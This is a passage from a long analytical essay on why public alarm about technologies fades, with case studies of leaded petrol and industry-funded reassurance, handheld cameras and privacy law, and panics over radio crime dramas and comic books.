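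Both acceptance and habituation would produce a calm public, so we need to know how people respond when the facts change. People who have weighed the deaths against the benefits should already know roughly how many deaths there are, so hearing the figure should not change their minds much. They should also be willing to spend about as much to prevent a road death as to prevent a similar person's death from another cause. Walker and colleagues contrast road travel with air travel, where the authorities may ground planes after a crash until they have applied its lessons. People who are merely used to road deaths would be more likely to change their minds when they hear the figures or learn of this contrast.

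People should also accept only the deaths that they could not prevent without large sacrifices. In 2019, 1,752 people died on Britain's roads, or about 2.7 per 100,000 people. The American rate that year was about 11.1. Americans drive further, but the British rate per mile was also less than half the American one, and driving is common in Britain too. Americans may have good reasons to prefer faster roads and larger vehicles even if more people die as a result. But it is hard to argue that they have knowingly chosen the extra deaths unless they know that other rich countries avoid them.

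The 1960s provide the best historical test of whether people had accepted road deaths because they had weighed them against the benefits of cars. Cars were at least as useful in 1966 as in 1956, so if people had been calm for that reason, a book about car design should not have disturbed them much. Instead, many were angry to learn that manufacturers could have prevented some of the deaths. Their earlier calm had probably depended in part on the belief, which the motor industry had encouraged since the 1920s, that careless people, not cars, caused the accidents. It was possible to raise the alarm again because the deaths were visible and someone had counted them. That was much harder with leaded petrol, where the harm was hidden as well as tolerated.

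## Leaded petrol

Of the seven cases, leaded petrol is the clearest example of an alarm that faded while the harm continued. Hardly anyone knew that lead from car exhausts was harming children, whereas Americans knew about road deaths and tolerated them. In 1926 a committee of experts found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, and for about 40 years afterwards the lead industry paid for nearly all the research on it.

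### Why companies added lead

An engine's pistons compress a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. More compression gives more power from the same fuel, but part of the mixture may then explode by itself, which causes a knocking sound, wastes power and can damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, would prevent this knocking in a gallon of petrol. That much lead cost about a penny. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it.

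The companies later told a government conference that they had no alternative to lead, but Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, shows that they knew of several. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, and Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. Powerful cars could have run on these blends instead of leaded petrol, although it took 10% to 20% alcohol to reduce knock as much as a few grams of lead, and benzene can cause leukaemia.

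Engines released the lead as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust and food. Lead is chemically similar to calcium, so it can interfere with the calcium that nerve cells use to send signals. Children are especially vulnerable because their brains are still developing and they often put their hands in their mouths. They also absorb 40% to 50% of the lead in their food, compared with 5% to 10% for adults, according to *Cognitive Impairment Induced by Lead Exposure during Lifespan*.

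### The alarm of 1924

Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how government and industry responded. A director at the Public Health Service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the risk, Midgley replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that eventually gave the Ethyl Corporation a veto over publication.

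The public alarm began in the last week of October 1924 at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. Of the 49 people who worked in its tetraethyl lead plant, five died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Newspapers called the substance "looney gas". New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau's animal experiments had used well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust build up.

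In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God". Hamilton replied that a company might control conditions inside a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted a month earlier that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of independent experts.

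### What the committee found

The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men, of whom 134 were drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, 57 did similar jobs with ordinary petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. It found some changes in the men's red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning from petrol. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

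This study could not have detected the harm that mattered most, because the men were all adults and had used leaded petrol for only about two years. To estimate the public's exposure, the committee relied on a test from Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik points out that lead may build up in an engine at first but cannot keep doing so. When independent researchers measured city air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had estimated.

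The committee did not claim to have proved leaded petrol safe. It warned that wider use and longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and it urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members thought their study was "half baked". But sales resumed, and the government did not pay for the follow-up.

### Why the reassurance lasted

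Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, argued that the industry should pay for further studies instead, and the Public Health Service agreed. Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory that the lead industry had built for him at the University of Cincinnati. At the 1925 conference he had promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that "an actual hazard exists". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this put the burden of proof on the critics, while the industry controlled most of the research that could have provided it.

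A hospital doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, to keep leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. That would have been too strict, because no study can rule out every possible harm. The committee's recommendation was more sensible than either rule. It would have allowed sales while the government paid for independent research, much as the National Institutes of Health later paid for tests of recombinant DNA.

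Kehoe taught that lead was a natural part of the human body, that people excreted it about as fast as they took it in, and that it was harmless below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children. His evidence that lead was natural was poor. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains that Kehoe first compared people who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant, who were also breathing it, and then studied Mexican villagers, who used lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe replied that old, well-used pottery released almost no lead.

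The evidence for the threshold was better, but it covered only visible illness. Doctors rarely saw this in people with less than 80 µg/dL of lead in their blood. Kehoe had not tested whether lower levels made it harder for children to learn.

That kind of harm was also very hard to notice. When refinery workers began hallucinating, everyone could see that something at the refinery had poisoned them. A child who did slightly worse at school because of lead had no symptom to show a doctor, and children do badly at school for many reasons. By the 1950s nearly all American children had raised levels of lead in their blood, so parents and teachers had no unexposed children to compare them with. Meanwhile, the manufacturers had dealt with the deaths that started the alarm by making their plants safer.

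The alarm over leaded petrol faded through false reassurance: people stopped worrying because they wrongly believed that experts had ruled out the danger. Unlike habituation, false reassurance lasts only while people do not know about the harm. It is easy to mistake such a case for one in which the technology is harmless, because experts report finding no harm in both. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the experts' methods could have detected the harm and whether anyone independent had checked.

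### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across the problem while using lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating the samples, so he built an ultra-clean laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. There he could measure much smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could, and he realised that scientists had been mistaking contamination for the natural level.

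Patterson published this argument in 1965. According to Caltech's *Lead*, an account from that October, he estimated that the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The average level in blood was about 25 µg/dL, a third to a half of the level at which doctors recognised lead poisoning. He and his colleagues also compared lead isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same mix of isotopes, but the mix in prehistoric seabed sediments was different.

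The isotopes were good evidence that the lead came from industry. The figure of 100 was less certain, because Patterson had to infer the natural level from the amounts of similar metals in the body. Later work on ancient human remains supported the figure. But Patterson had not measured any effect on health, so he had not shown that the unnatural level was harmful. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called him "woefully ignorant" of biology and recommended publication so that others could see his mistakes.

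Both men testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1966. When asked whether doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of obvious poisoning, Kehoe said that few people would be "as certain as I am at this point". Patterson replied that the body responds to a poison by degrees, so there was no reason to expect harm to begin suddenly at a threshold. Needleman reports that after Patterson rejected an approach from the Ethyl Corporation, he lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired.

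### Needleman's study of teeth

Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, supplied the evidence of harm that Patterson lacked. Blood tests mostly show recent exposure, so a seven-year-old who had taken in a lot of lead as a toddler might test normal. Needleman measured lead in dentine, the hard tissue inside teeth, which stores it for years. His team collected milk teeth from about 2,500 primary school children in Massachusetts.

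In the main comparison, published in 1979, 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth took the same tests as 100 children with low levels. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored between four and five IQ points lower on average and did worse on tests of language and attention. Teachers also rated the behaviour of more than 2,000 children, and reported more problems, such as distractibility, in those with more lead in their teeth.

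Children with more lead in their bodies often come from poorer families, and poverty could also affect their scores. Needleman's team allowed for differences in family background, but no study of this kind can allow for everything. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating data, and official inquiries cleared him. More neutral researchers also had doubts. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* cites a 1994 review of 26 studies in which Stuart Pocock and colleagues concluded that low levels of lead might cause a small loss of IQ, but that other explanations remained possible.

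The evidence became stronger when *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) combined data from several countries. It found lower IQ even among children whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 µg/dL, an eighth of Kehoe's threshold for children, and no sign of a safe level. Animal experiments, in which researchers control the dose, also show that lead damages the developing brain. The exact size of the effect is still uncertain, but Kehoe's claim that such exposures were harmless was wrong.

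### The phase-out

The United States began removing lead from petrol before Needleman published his results, and largely for a different reason. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other pollutants by 90%. GM planned to do this with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust gases, and lead ruins the platinum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed limits on lead on health grounds in 1972, but *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support them in public.

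The EPA's first limits took effect in January 1975. The Ethyl Corporation had sued, and in late 1974 a panel of appeal judges ruled in its favour. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the EPA could act without proving actual harm, the opposite of the rule Kehoe had proposed in 1925. By 1986 petrol contained over 98% less lead than in 1970, and in 1996 a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect. The average blood lead level of young children fell from about 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

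Some of that fall came from removing lead from paint and food cans, but experience in other countries confirms that petrol was a major source. In Shanghai, 57.8% of children had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood in 1997, when the city began to phase out leaded petrol. A year later the figure was 25.7%, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

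Companies that made lead additives continued to resist. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how one of them, Octel, ran newspaper advertisements in New Zealand headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", warning about benzene in the exhaust from high-octane unleaded petrol. In late 1994 the country's energy minister began to waver over the phase-out.

Poorer countries took longest to give up leaded petrol. When the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it in 2002, 117 countries still used the fuel. Many needed help to upgrade their refineries or faced opposition from local oil dealers. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, though some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) estimates that a worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year.

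### How much intelligence Americans lost

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated lead's total effect on IQ in the United States. They used blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. There were no reliable national figures before 1976, so they calculated how blood lead varied with the use of leaded petrol from 1976 to 1993, and used that relationship to estimate levels back to 1940. They then divided people into seven bands by blood lead in early childhood, multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss expected at that level, and added up the results.

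People alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points per person. Those born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

Most of this loss was among children whom no doctor would have diagnosed with lead poisoning. About 4.7 million people had childhood blood lead levels of at least 30 µg/dL, and McFarland and colleagues estimate that these people lost 7.4 points each, or 35 million points altogether. That is about 4% of the total loss. The rest came from smaller losses spread over many more people.

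The paper gives its estimate as 824,097,690, but the estimate is much less precise than that. The published margins of error cover the number of people in each band but not the IQ loss per person. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study that implies a loss of about 10 points at 30 µg/dL, a third more than McFarland and colleagues used for the highest band. If poverty explains part of the link between lead and IQ, the true loss is smaller. The lead levels before 1976 are also predictions.

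The total includes lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide*, which still relies on the 2022 estimate, attributes all of it to leaded petrol. Most of it probably comes from petrol, the main source of exposure from the 1940s to the late 1980s. McFarland and colleagues expect the total to fall to 709 million by 2030, only because many of the people affected will have died.

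### The cost of waiting

The first alarm had mostly faded by January 1926, when the committee reported, although New York City kept its ban until at least late 1927. The first federal limits came 49 years after the report. Exposure grew enormously in between, and by the early 1970s American cars were using at least 200,000 tons of lead a year. Leaded petrol was not eliminated worldwide until 95 years after the report.

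Society eventually corrected the mistake. Scientists found the harm, a court let the government act, and children's blood lead fell sharply. This shows that people can adapt even after decades of false reassurance, but the correction could not restore what children had already lost. By McFarland and colleagues' figures, people born between 1961 and 1975 lost about 346 million IQ points, 42% of the national total. If the government had paid for the research that the 1926 committee wanted, even a 30-year study could have finished before any of them were born.

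Earlier research might have missed the effect on IQ, since nobody had yet thought of testing children's teeth. But measuring the lead in city air would have been much easier, and could have shown that the committee had badly underestimated people's exposure. Avoiding the harm would not have been very expensive either. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that removing lead would save more than ten times as much in health care as it would cost to switch to alternatives.

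The timing of the correction also depended partly on luck. Patterson was studying the age of the Earth, not public health, and he needed other funders when his contracts ended. Somebody else might have reopened the question, because the Surgeon General had already told the Senate in 1966 that low levels of lead might harm children. But if lead had not damaged catalytic converters, the EPA would have had only the health argument, which few scientists would then defend in public. The phase-out would probably have started several years later, and in the meantime most American children would have kept absorbing enough lead to lower their IQ.

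## Handheld cameras and privacy

The harm done by an unwanted photograph depends much more on what people mind than the harm done by lead, which lowers a child's IQ whether or not anyone objects. What people mind has changed a great deal since George Eastman began selling the first easy-to-use camera in 1888. Strangers now photograph each other far more often and complain about it far less. Judging whether the feared harm came therefore requires choosing between the standards of 1890 and today's.

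### The camera fiend

Before the 1880s it was hard to photograph people against their will, because they had to keep still in front of bulky equipment. Eastman's Kodak was small enough to be handheld. According to George Eastman Museum's *Kodak camera*, the owner pulled a string, pressed a button to take the picture and turned a key to wind on the film. The camera cost $25, about $625 in 2017 dollars, and came with enough film for 100 pictures. Owners then sent the whole camera back to Rochester, New York, where the company developed the pictures and put in a new roll for $10, according to WXXI News' *Eastman Museum Acquires Rare Early Kodak Film*. Photographers no longer needed a darkroom or much skill, and the people they photographed might never know a picture had been taken.

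Complaints soon followed. A PBS history quoted in Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004) describes the "camera fiend", who prowled beach resorts to photograph women bathers unawares. One resort posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and for a time visitors could not take them into the Washington Monument. The Hartford Courant worried that a "sedate citizen" might be photographed in a moment of silliness and the picture passed around among his Sunday School children. An 1890 newspaper piece, quoted in PRIVACY Forum's *The Kodak Fiend* (2012), called the fiend "merciless and omnipresent".

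Some people made money from pictures of other people. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* describes how Elizabeth Peck's face appeared in a whiskey advertisement without her consent. According to Brewminate, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer in 1888 for selling pictures that combined women's heads with other women's naked bodies. Americans have since dropped most of their objections to casual snapshots, but they still object to faked nudes and to advertisements that use people's pictures without consent.

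### Warren and Brandeis's argument

In December 1890, two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published *The Right to Privacy* in the Harvard Law Review. They complained mainly about newspaper gossip, but they based one of their best legal arguments on the new cameras.

Defamation law protected reputations, so it was no help against an accurate picture that did the subject no discredit. Contract law helped only people who had an agreement with the photographer. In an English case of 1888, a photographer took a woman's portrait, then exhibited and sold copies. The court stopped him, partly because her agreement to sit for him implied that he would not do this. But when the judge asked about a picture taken "on the sly", her own lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to rely on. Handheld cameras made this gap in the law much more important.

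Warren and Brandeis proposed to fill the gap by analogy. Courts already stopped people from publishing others' private letters, even those with no literary or commercial value. In 1849 an English court had stopped a man from publishing a catalogue that described etchings by Queen Victoria and Prince Albert, although copyright would not have prevented a description. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the judges were really protecting a general right "to be let alone", and that the same right should cover a person's face. It would not apply to matters of public interest or to facts that people had published about themselves. Publishers who violated it could not defend themselves by showing that the material was true or that they had meant no harm.

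In the article, Warren and Brandeis also predicted that each intrusion would lower social standards and make readers want more gossip, because in that trade "the supply creates the demand". If they were right, complaints might eventually stop because people no longer cared, even if the newspapers behaved no better. But they also thought that civilisation had made people "more sensitive to publicity", so by their own account the standard they were defending was fairly new.

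### From flour advertisements to intimate images

New York's highest court refused to recognise a right to privacy in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Company* (1902). A flour company had put Abigail Roberson's portrait on about 25,000 advertisements without asking her. She said that people who recognised her had jeered, and that the shock had made her ill. The court ruled four to three that she had no claim. Chief Judge Alton Parker wrote that the law contained no right to privacy and that creating one would lead to a flood of lawsuits. He also remarked that other people would have taken the use of their picture as a compliment.

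Newspapers were outraged, according to *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*, and at its next session, in 1903, the state legislature prohibited using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The following year Parker, by then the Democratic candidate for president, complained about photographers who followed him around. Roberson reminded him in an open letter that he had denied her the protection he now wanted.

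Georgia's Supreme Court went further in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Company* (1905). The insurer had printed a photograph of the artist Paolo Pavesich next to one of a shabby, sickly-looking man. The text implied that Pavesich had wisely bought life insurance and the other man had not, although Pavesich had no policy with the company. The judges unanimously recognised a right to privacy that did not depend on any statute, and courts in nearly every other state eventually followed.

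None of this did much to stop camera fiends from photographing strangers. Pavesich had posed for his portrait, and the insurer got the negative from the photographer. Someone photographed by a stranger on a beach still had little protection unless the picture ended up in an advertisement, and that remains broadly true in the United States. Around 2000 the artist Philip-Lorca diCorcia secretly photographed passers-by in Times Square, and a gallery sold the prints for $20,000 or more. One of his subjects, an Orthodox Jew named Erno Nussenzweig, objected on religious grounds and sued under the 1903 statute. In 2006 a New York judge dismissed the lawsuit because the pictures were art rather than trade.

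Germany made a different choice. Since 1907 its law has generally required a person's consent before anyone publishes a picture of them, with exceptions such as news and crowd scenes. Germans took up photography as eagerly as Americans did, so people could accept the camera and still object to what some photographers did with it.

Attitudes to intimate images have, if anything, become stricter. Comstock enforced public morals, but modern lawmakers treat the person in the picture as the victim. In 2015 England and Wales made it a crime to share someone's private sexual pictures without consent in order to cause distress, and nearly every US state has a similar law. In May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The act also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48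 hours of a valid request. Warren and Brandeis had wanted criminal penalties for invasions of privacy, but recognised that only legislatures could create them.

### Thierer and Sacasas

Adam Thierer made photography the main case study of a June 2014 essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front. He thinks widespread public photography must have been far more jarring in the late 1800s than new technologies are today. Yet people "muddled through". Their attitudes to cameras changed quickly, they developed etiquette for dealing with those who misused them, and they turned to the law for serious harms. Optimists about AI hope people will adapt to it in a similar way.

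This is a fair description of what happened, but it combines adaptation with habituation. Etiquette that stops people from taking pictures in a changing room reduces intrusions, whereas bathers who stop minding a stranger's camera complain less about the same number of intrusions. Thierer does not try to work out how much each contributed. The legal history suggests that rules dealt mainly with advertisements and intimate pictures, while Americans mostly got used to everyday snapshots.

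Thierer was responding to the technology critic L. M. Sacasas, who had published a list of advice for technology writers. One item warned that even if people "eventually acclimate" to the changes a technology brings, this does not prove that the changes were "inconsequential or benign". Thierer called this "undoubtedly true", but argued that people's ability to adjust is still worth studying and that living through change makes them more resilient.

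In The Frailest Thing's *A Reply to Adam Thierer*, Sacasas agreed that the subject deserved study but was less sure about the benefits of living through change. People can learn a lot from a tragedy, but nobody should put others through one for that reason. He also distinguished risks that people choose from risks that others impose on them, especially when those who bear the risk gain least from it. The distinction applies to the early Kodak, whose owner chose to buy it and enjoyed the pictures, while the woman on the beach had no say and might be humiliated.

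Thierer had already conceded, in his first reply on Technology Liberation Front, that the two sides might never agree on how to judge whether a change was benign, and might have to settle for "something gained, something lost". Sacasas was "almost certain" that agreement would be elusive, and wanted each side to be open about the values behind its judgements. Thierer's concession weakens his case study considerably. Without an agreed measure, the history of photography can show that people stopped objecting, but neither writer can use it to show whether things turned out well or badly.

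### Judging a change by the values it helped to form

Two essays from October 2025 support Sacasas's position. Freddie deBoer's *Sometimes Things Get Worse* complains that people demand stronger evidence for worries about technology than for most other claims about society. *The Doomers Were Right*, on the forum LessWrong, makes the bolder argument that critics often predicted the change correctly, and that later generations approve of the result because they judge it by values the change helped to form.

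The history of the camera fits this well. Critics in 1890 said that ordinary people would lose control over who saw them and when, and to a large extent that happened. Most people alive today grew up with cameras and see little wrong with that loss. The coffee houses that kings feared also fit, because the people who now approve of the revolutions grew up in societies those revolutions shaped.

Another of the essay's examples fits badly. Some people feared that the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons would lead players to satanism. Millions of people have played it, and satanism remains a tiny religion. Players may have grown fonder of monsters, but worried parents had not predicted that, and accepting such a loose resemblance would prove almost any critic right. By the essay's own account, many predicted dangers never came. The essay gives a good reason not to treat today's approval as proof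 that past critics were wrong, but it does not show that they were usually right.

The argument also undermines the critics' own standards. If today's tolerance is suspect because cameras helped form it, the desire for privacy in 1890 is suspect too, since Warren and Brandeis thought modern life had formed it. The historian Sarah Igo, quoted by Brewminate, calls prying into other people's affairs "an age-old feature of village life". There was no original, neutral generation whose opinion could settle the matter. It is more useful to ask why people stopped objecting and what they gave up when they did.

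### Ten homes under constant recording

Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues in Helsinki watched people get used to a loss of privacy. They installed video cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households for a year and logged what the residents did on their computers, phones and televisions. The twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

According to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), a university press release, the recording annoyed, worried or angered all but one of the twelve participants. Their concerns levelled off after about three months. CNN reports that ten of them said they had got used to the lack of privacy. Nobody's distress was comparable to depression on a standard scale, but one household left after six months because it found the intrusion unbearable.

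Most participants had stopped minding the recording in general, but they had changed how they lived. All but one took steps to avoid the sensors. Some gave up favourite activities, and others hid them or did them away from home. Being filmed naked or having sex particularly troubled them. The computer logging bothered them as much as the cameras, and some went to internet cafés so the researchers could not see their searches. Oulasvirta said the new routines made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could disrupt those routines.

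The participants still wanted privacy, and they kept some of it by giving up part of their normal life at home. Children had done much the same when they stopped playing in the street to avoid cars. If the researchers had asked only about worry, they might have concluded that people can adjust to constant recording without giving up much.

Twelve people is a very small sample, and people who answer an advertisement for a study like this probably value privacy less than most. The participants also knew who was recording them and why, and the researchers found that this made surveillance seem less threatening. Other people might therefore find surveillance harder to get used to. But a one-year study of adults provides little evidence about people who grow up under observation and never form the habits these participants were trying to protect.

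### Learning or loss

Sometimes people's standards change because they have learned something. The sedate citizen of Hartford feared that one undignified photograph would damage his standing. Once nearly everyone appears in such photographs, each one does much less damage, because viewers know that anybody can look silly for a moment. The harm came largely from other people's disapproval, so it shrank as people disapproved less. This change counts as learning because people today could give the Hartford Courant a reason for no longer worrying, beyond simply being used to such photographs.

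Experience is a poorer guide when harm is rare or delayed. The computer scientist Bob Briscoe told CNN that people become complacent because giving up privacy so rarely causes them trouble. But they cannot take the information back, and a future government might use it in ways they didn't expect. People who found snapshots harmless when kept in albums still don't know whether photos are harmless when software can search them by face.

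A change in privacy standards is a loss when people stop objecting but still have their original reasons for objecting. Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University told CNN that some people respond to online tracking by giving up, because they think their privacy is already gone. They stop objecting because they don't expect it to achieve anything, not because they have decided that tracking is acceptable.

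The law can make this kind of loss permanent. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that American privacy law limits surveillance according to what people expect, while people keep getting used to being watched. Suppose, using an invented figure, that judges allow any intrusion up to 10% greater than what people are used to, and that people then get used to the new level. After eight rounds the permitted level has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A society could arrive this way, through steps that each looked minor, at a degree of surveillance that nobody chose and that it would have refused in a single step.

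One way to tell learning from resignation is to offer people their privacy back and see whether they take it. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most users refused. This shows that their earlier silence was not consent, though not that they cared much, since refusing took one tap. The Helsinki participants went to real trouble to avoid being recorded, but hardly anyone today crosses the street to stay out of a tourist's photograph. The change in attitudes to casual snapshots therefore looks mostly like learning, while much of the apparent acceptance of constant tracking looks like resignation.

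A minority may have good reasons to keep objecting to something after most people have learned that it does them little harm. Nussenzweig's objection was religious, so experience with harmless snapshots would not have answered it. When most people objected to unauthorised portraits in 1902, New York changed its law within a year. By 2006, too few people shared Nussenzweig's objection to make another change likely.

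## Radio, comic books and the move of attention to newer media

Researchers never properly established whether radio crime dramas harmed the children of the 1930s. Parents eventually began worrying about television instead, which is an example of attention shift. Hardly anyone today knows the answer for radio, whereas most people could explain why a stranger's holiday snapshot does them little harm. Comic books look like a similar case, but their publishers censored themselves at the height of the alarm, which makes it harder to explain why the alarm faded.

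### Radio thrillers

The psychologist Amy Orben reports in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and their children listened for one to three hours a day.

Time reported that mothers in Scarsdale, a New York suburb, thought the radio programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar". The mothers voted on which programmes were best, and their children disagreed with most of their judgments. "I want a blood-curdling murder," one child wrote.

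In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, and had worse general health and more trouble eating and sleeping.

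The dramas may not have caused these problems, since children who were already anxious may have listened more. To find out, Preston would have needed something like a group of families who agreed to switch off the thrillers for a few months. Her idea of addiction also seems too broad, because if it covers more than half of all children, it probably includes a lot of ordinary enthusiasm.

For a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, John DeBoer questioned 738 schoolchildren and connected 148 to a modified lie detector. According to Time's *Measured Thrills*, these children often had violent physical reactions to radio drama, but this shows only that the programmes excited them. *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941) mentions studies in which children in juvenile court often admitted that gangster programmes had influenced them. It also cites a researcher who found that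 delinquent and non-delinquent boys from similar neighbourhoods liked much the same programmes, and it calls for much more research.

Psychologists did little of that research. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, reviewed periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found many experts saying the thrillers were harmless for most listeners, or even good for them as an emotional release. These experts had hardly more evidence than the worried parents.

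### Wertham and the comics code

By the early 1950s American publishers were regularly producing more than 600 comic books and selling nearly a billion copies a year, according to the library scholar Carol Tilley (Boing Boing, 2013). More than 90% of children read them. Teachers, judges and parents' groups had been complaining since the 1940s, but the best-known critic was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children.

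In *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham (1954) argued that crime comics helped turn children into delinquents. He counted any comic that depicted crime, whatever its setting, including Superman. He wanted the government to restrict sales to young readers but opposed outright censorship.

That year a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency. Publishers responded by forming an association, which adopted a strict code on matters such as drug use, the punishment of criminals and respect for authority. CBLDF's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), from a group that defends comics against censorship, says the code almost destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. Superhero comics survived with changes. Batman, for example, gained a love interest, Batwoman, to dispel any idea that he and Robin were a couple.

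Wertham's papers became widely available in 2010, and Tilley compared his case notes with the book. Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes what she found. Wertham had split the remarks of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what appear to be five boys. He left out Carlisle's comment that he had also learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, without mentioning her reading disability or her gang. In her 2012 article, quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*, Tilley concludes that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

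Even accurate case notes could not have proved Wertham's claim that comics contributed to delinquency. If nine in ten children read comics, about nine in ten delinquents would read them even if comics had no effect. Tilley's discovery removes much of the evidence of harm but doesn't show that comics were harmless. It also can't explain why people stopped worrying, because it came more than 50 years after they did.

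### Orben's four stages

Orben found Preston's paper in an Oxford library while finishing a doctorate on social media. In the ITIF podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, she recalls feeling that if she replaced "radio" with "social media", the paper could have been written in the present day. She later described a repeating cycle and named it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

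Orben calls the first stage of the cycle panic creation. A technology becomes popular enough to take up much of children's time. People tend to assume that technology drives social change, so they connect the new technology with whatever already worries them about the young, such as rising delinquency. Politicians, editors and religious leaders then amplify the worry.

The next stage is political outsourcing. Politicians can win support by standing up to a technology company on behalf of children, which is easier than dealing with poverty or admitting that they cut youth services. But they also need a solution, so they fund scientists to look for one.

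Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers have no general theory from earlier media, so they begin with a crude question, such as whether the new technology makes children aggressive. They ask only later which children it affects and what kind of content matters. By then they have repeated much of the research on the previous technology.

In the last stage, "no progress; new panic", a newer technology becomes popular while research on the older one is still too slow and too contested to guide policy. Public worry and research money move to the newer technology, and by then the older one is an ordinary part of life. Orben writes that evidence did not ease the worry about radio, comics, television, video games or social media, and that "society simply moves on". Researchers disagree about whether interest in the old technology collapses quickly or fades gradually.

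Rob Atkinson, ITIF's founder and the podcast's co-host, is more optimistic about how panics end. He says they go away when people realise that the technology is "pretty good, not perfect". He remembers secretly listening to rock music late at night as a teenager and thinks he turned out fine. He may be right about radio, but Orben's account doesn't support him, because in her last stage people lose interest without reaching a conclusion.

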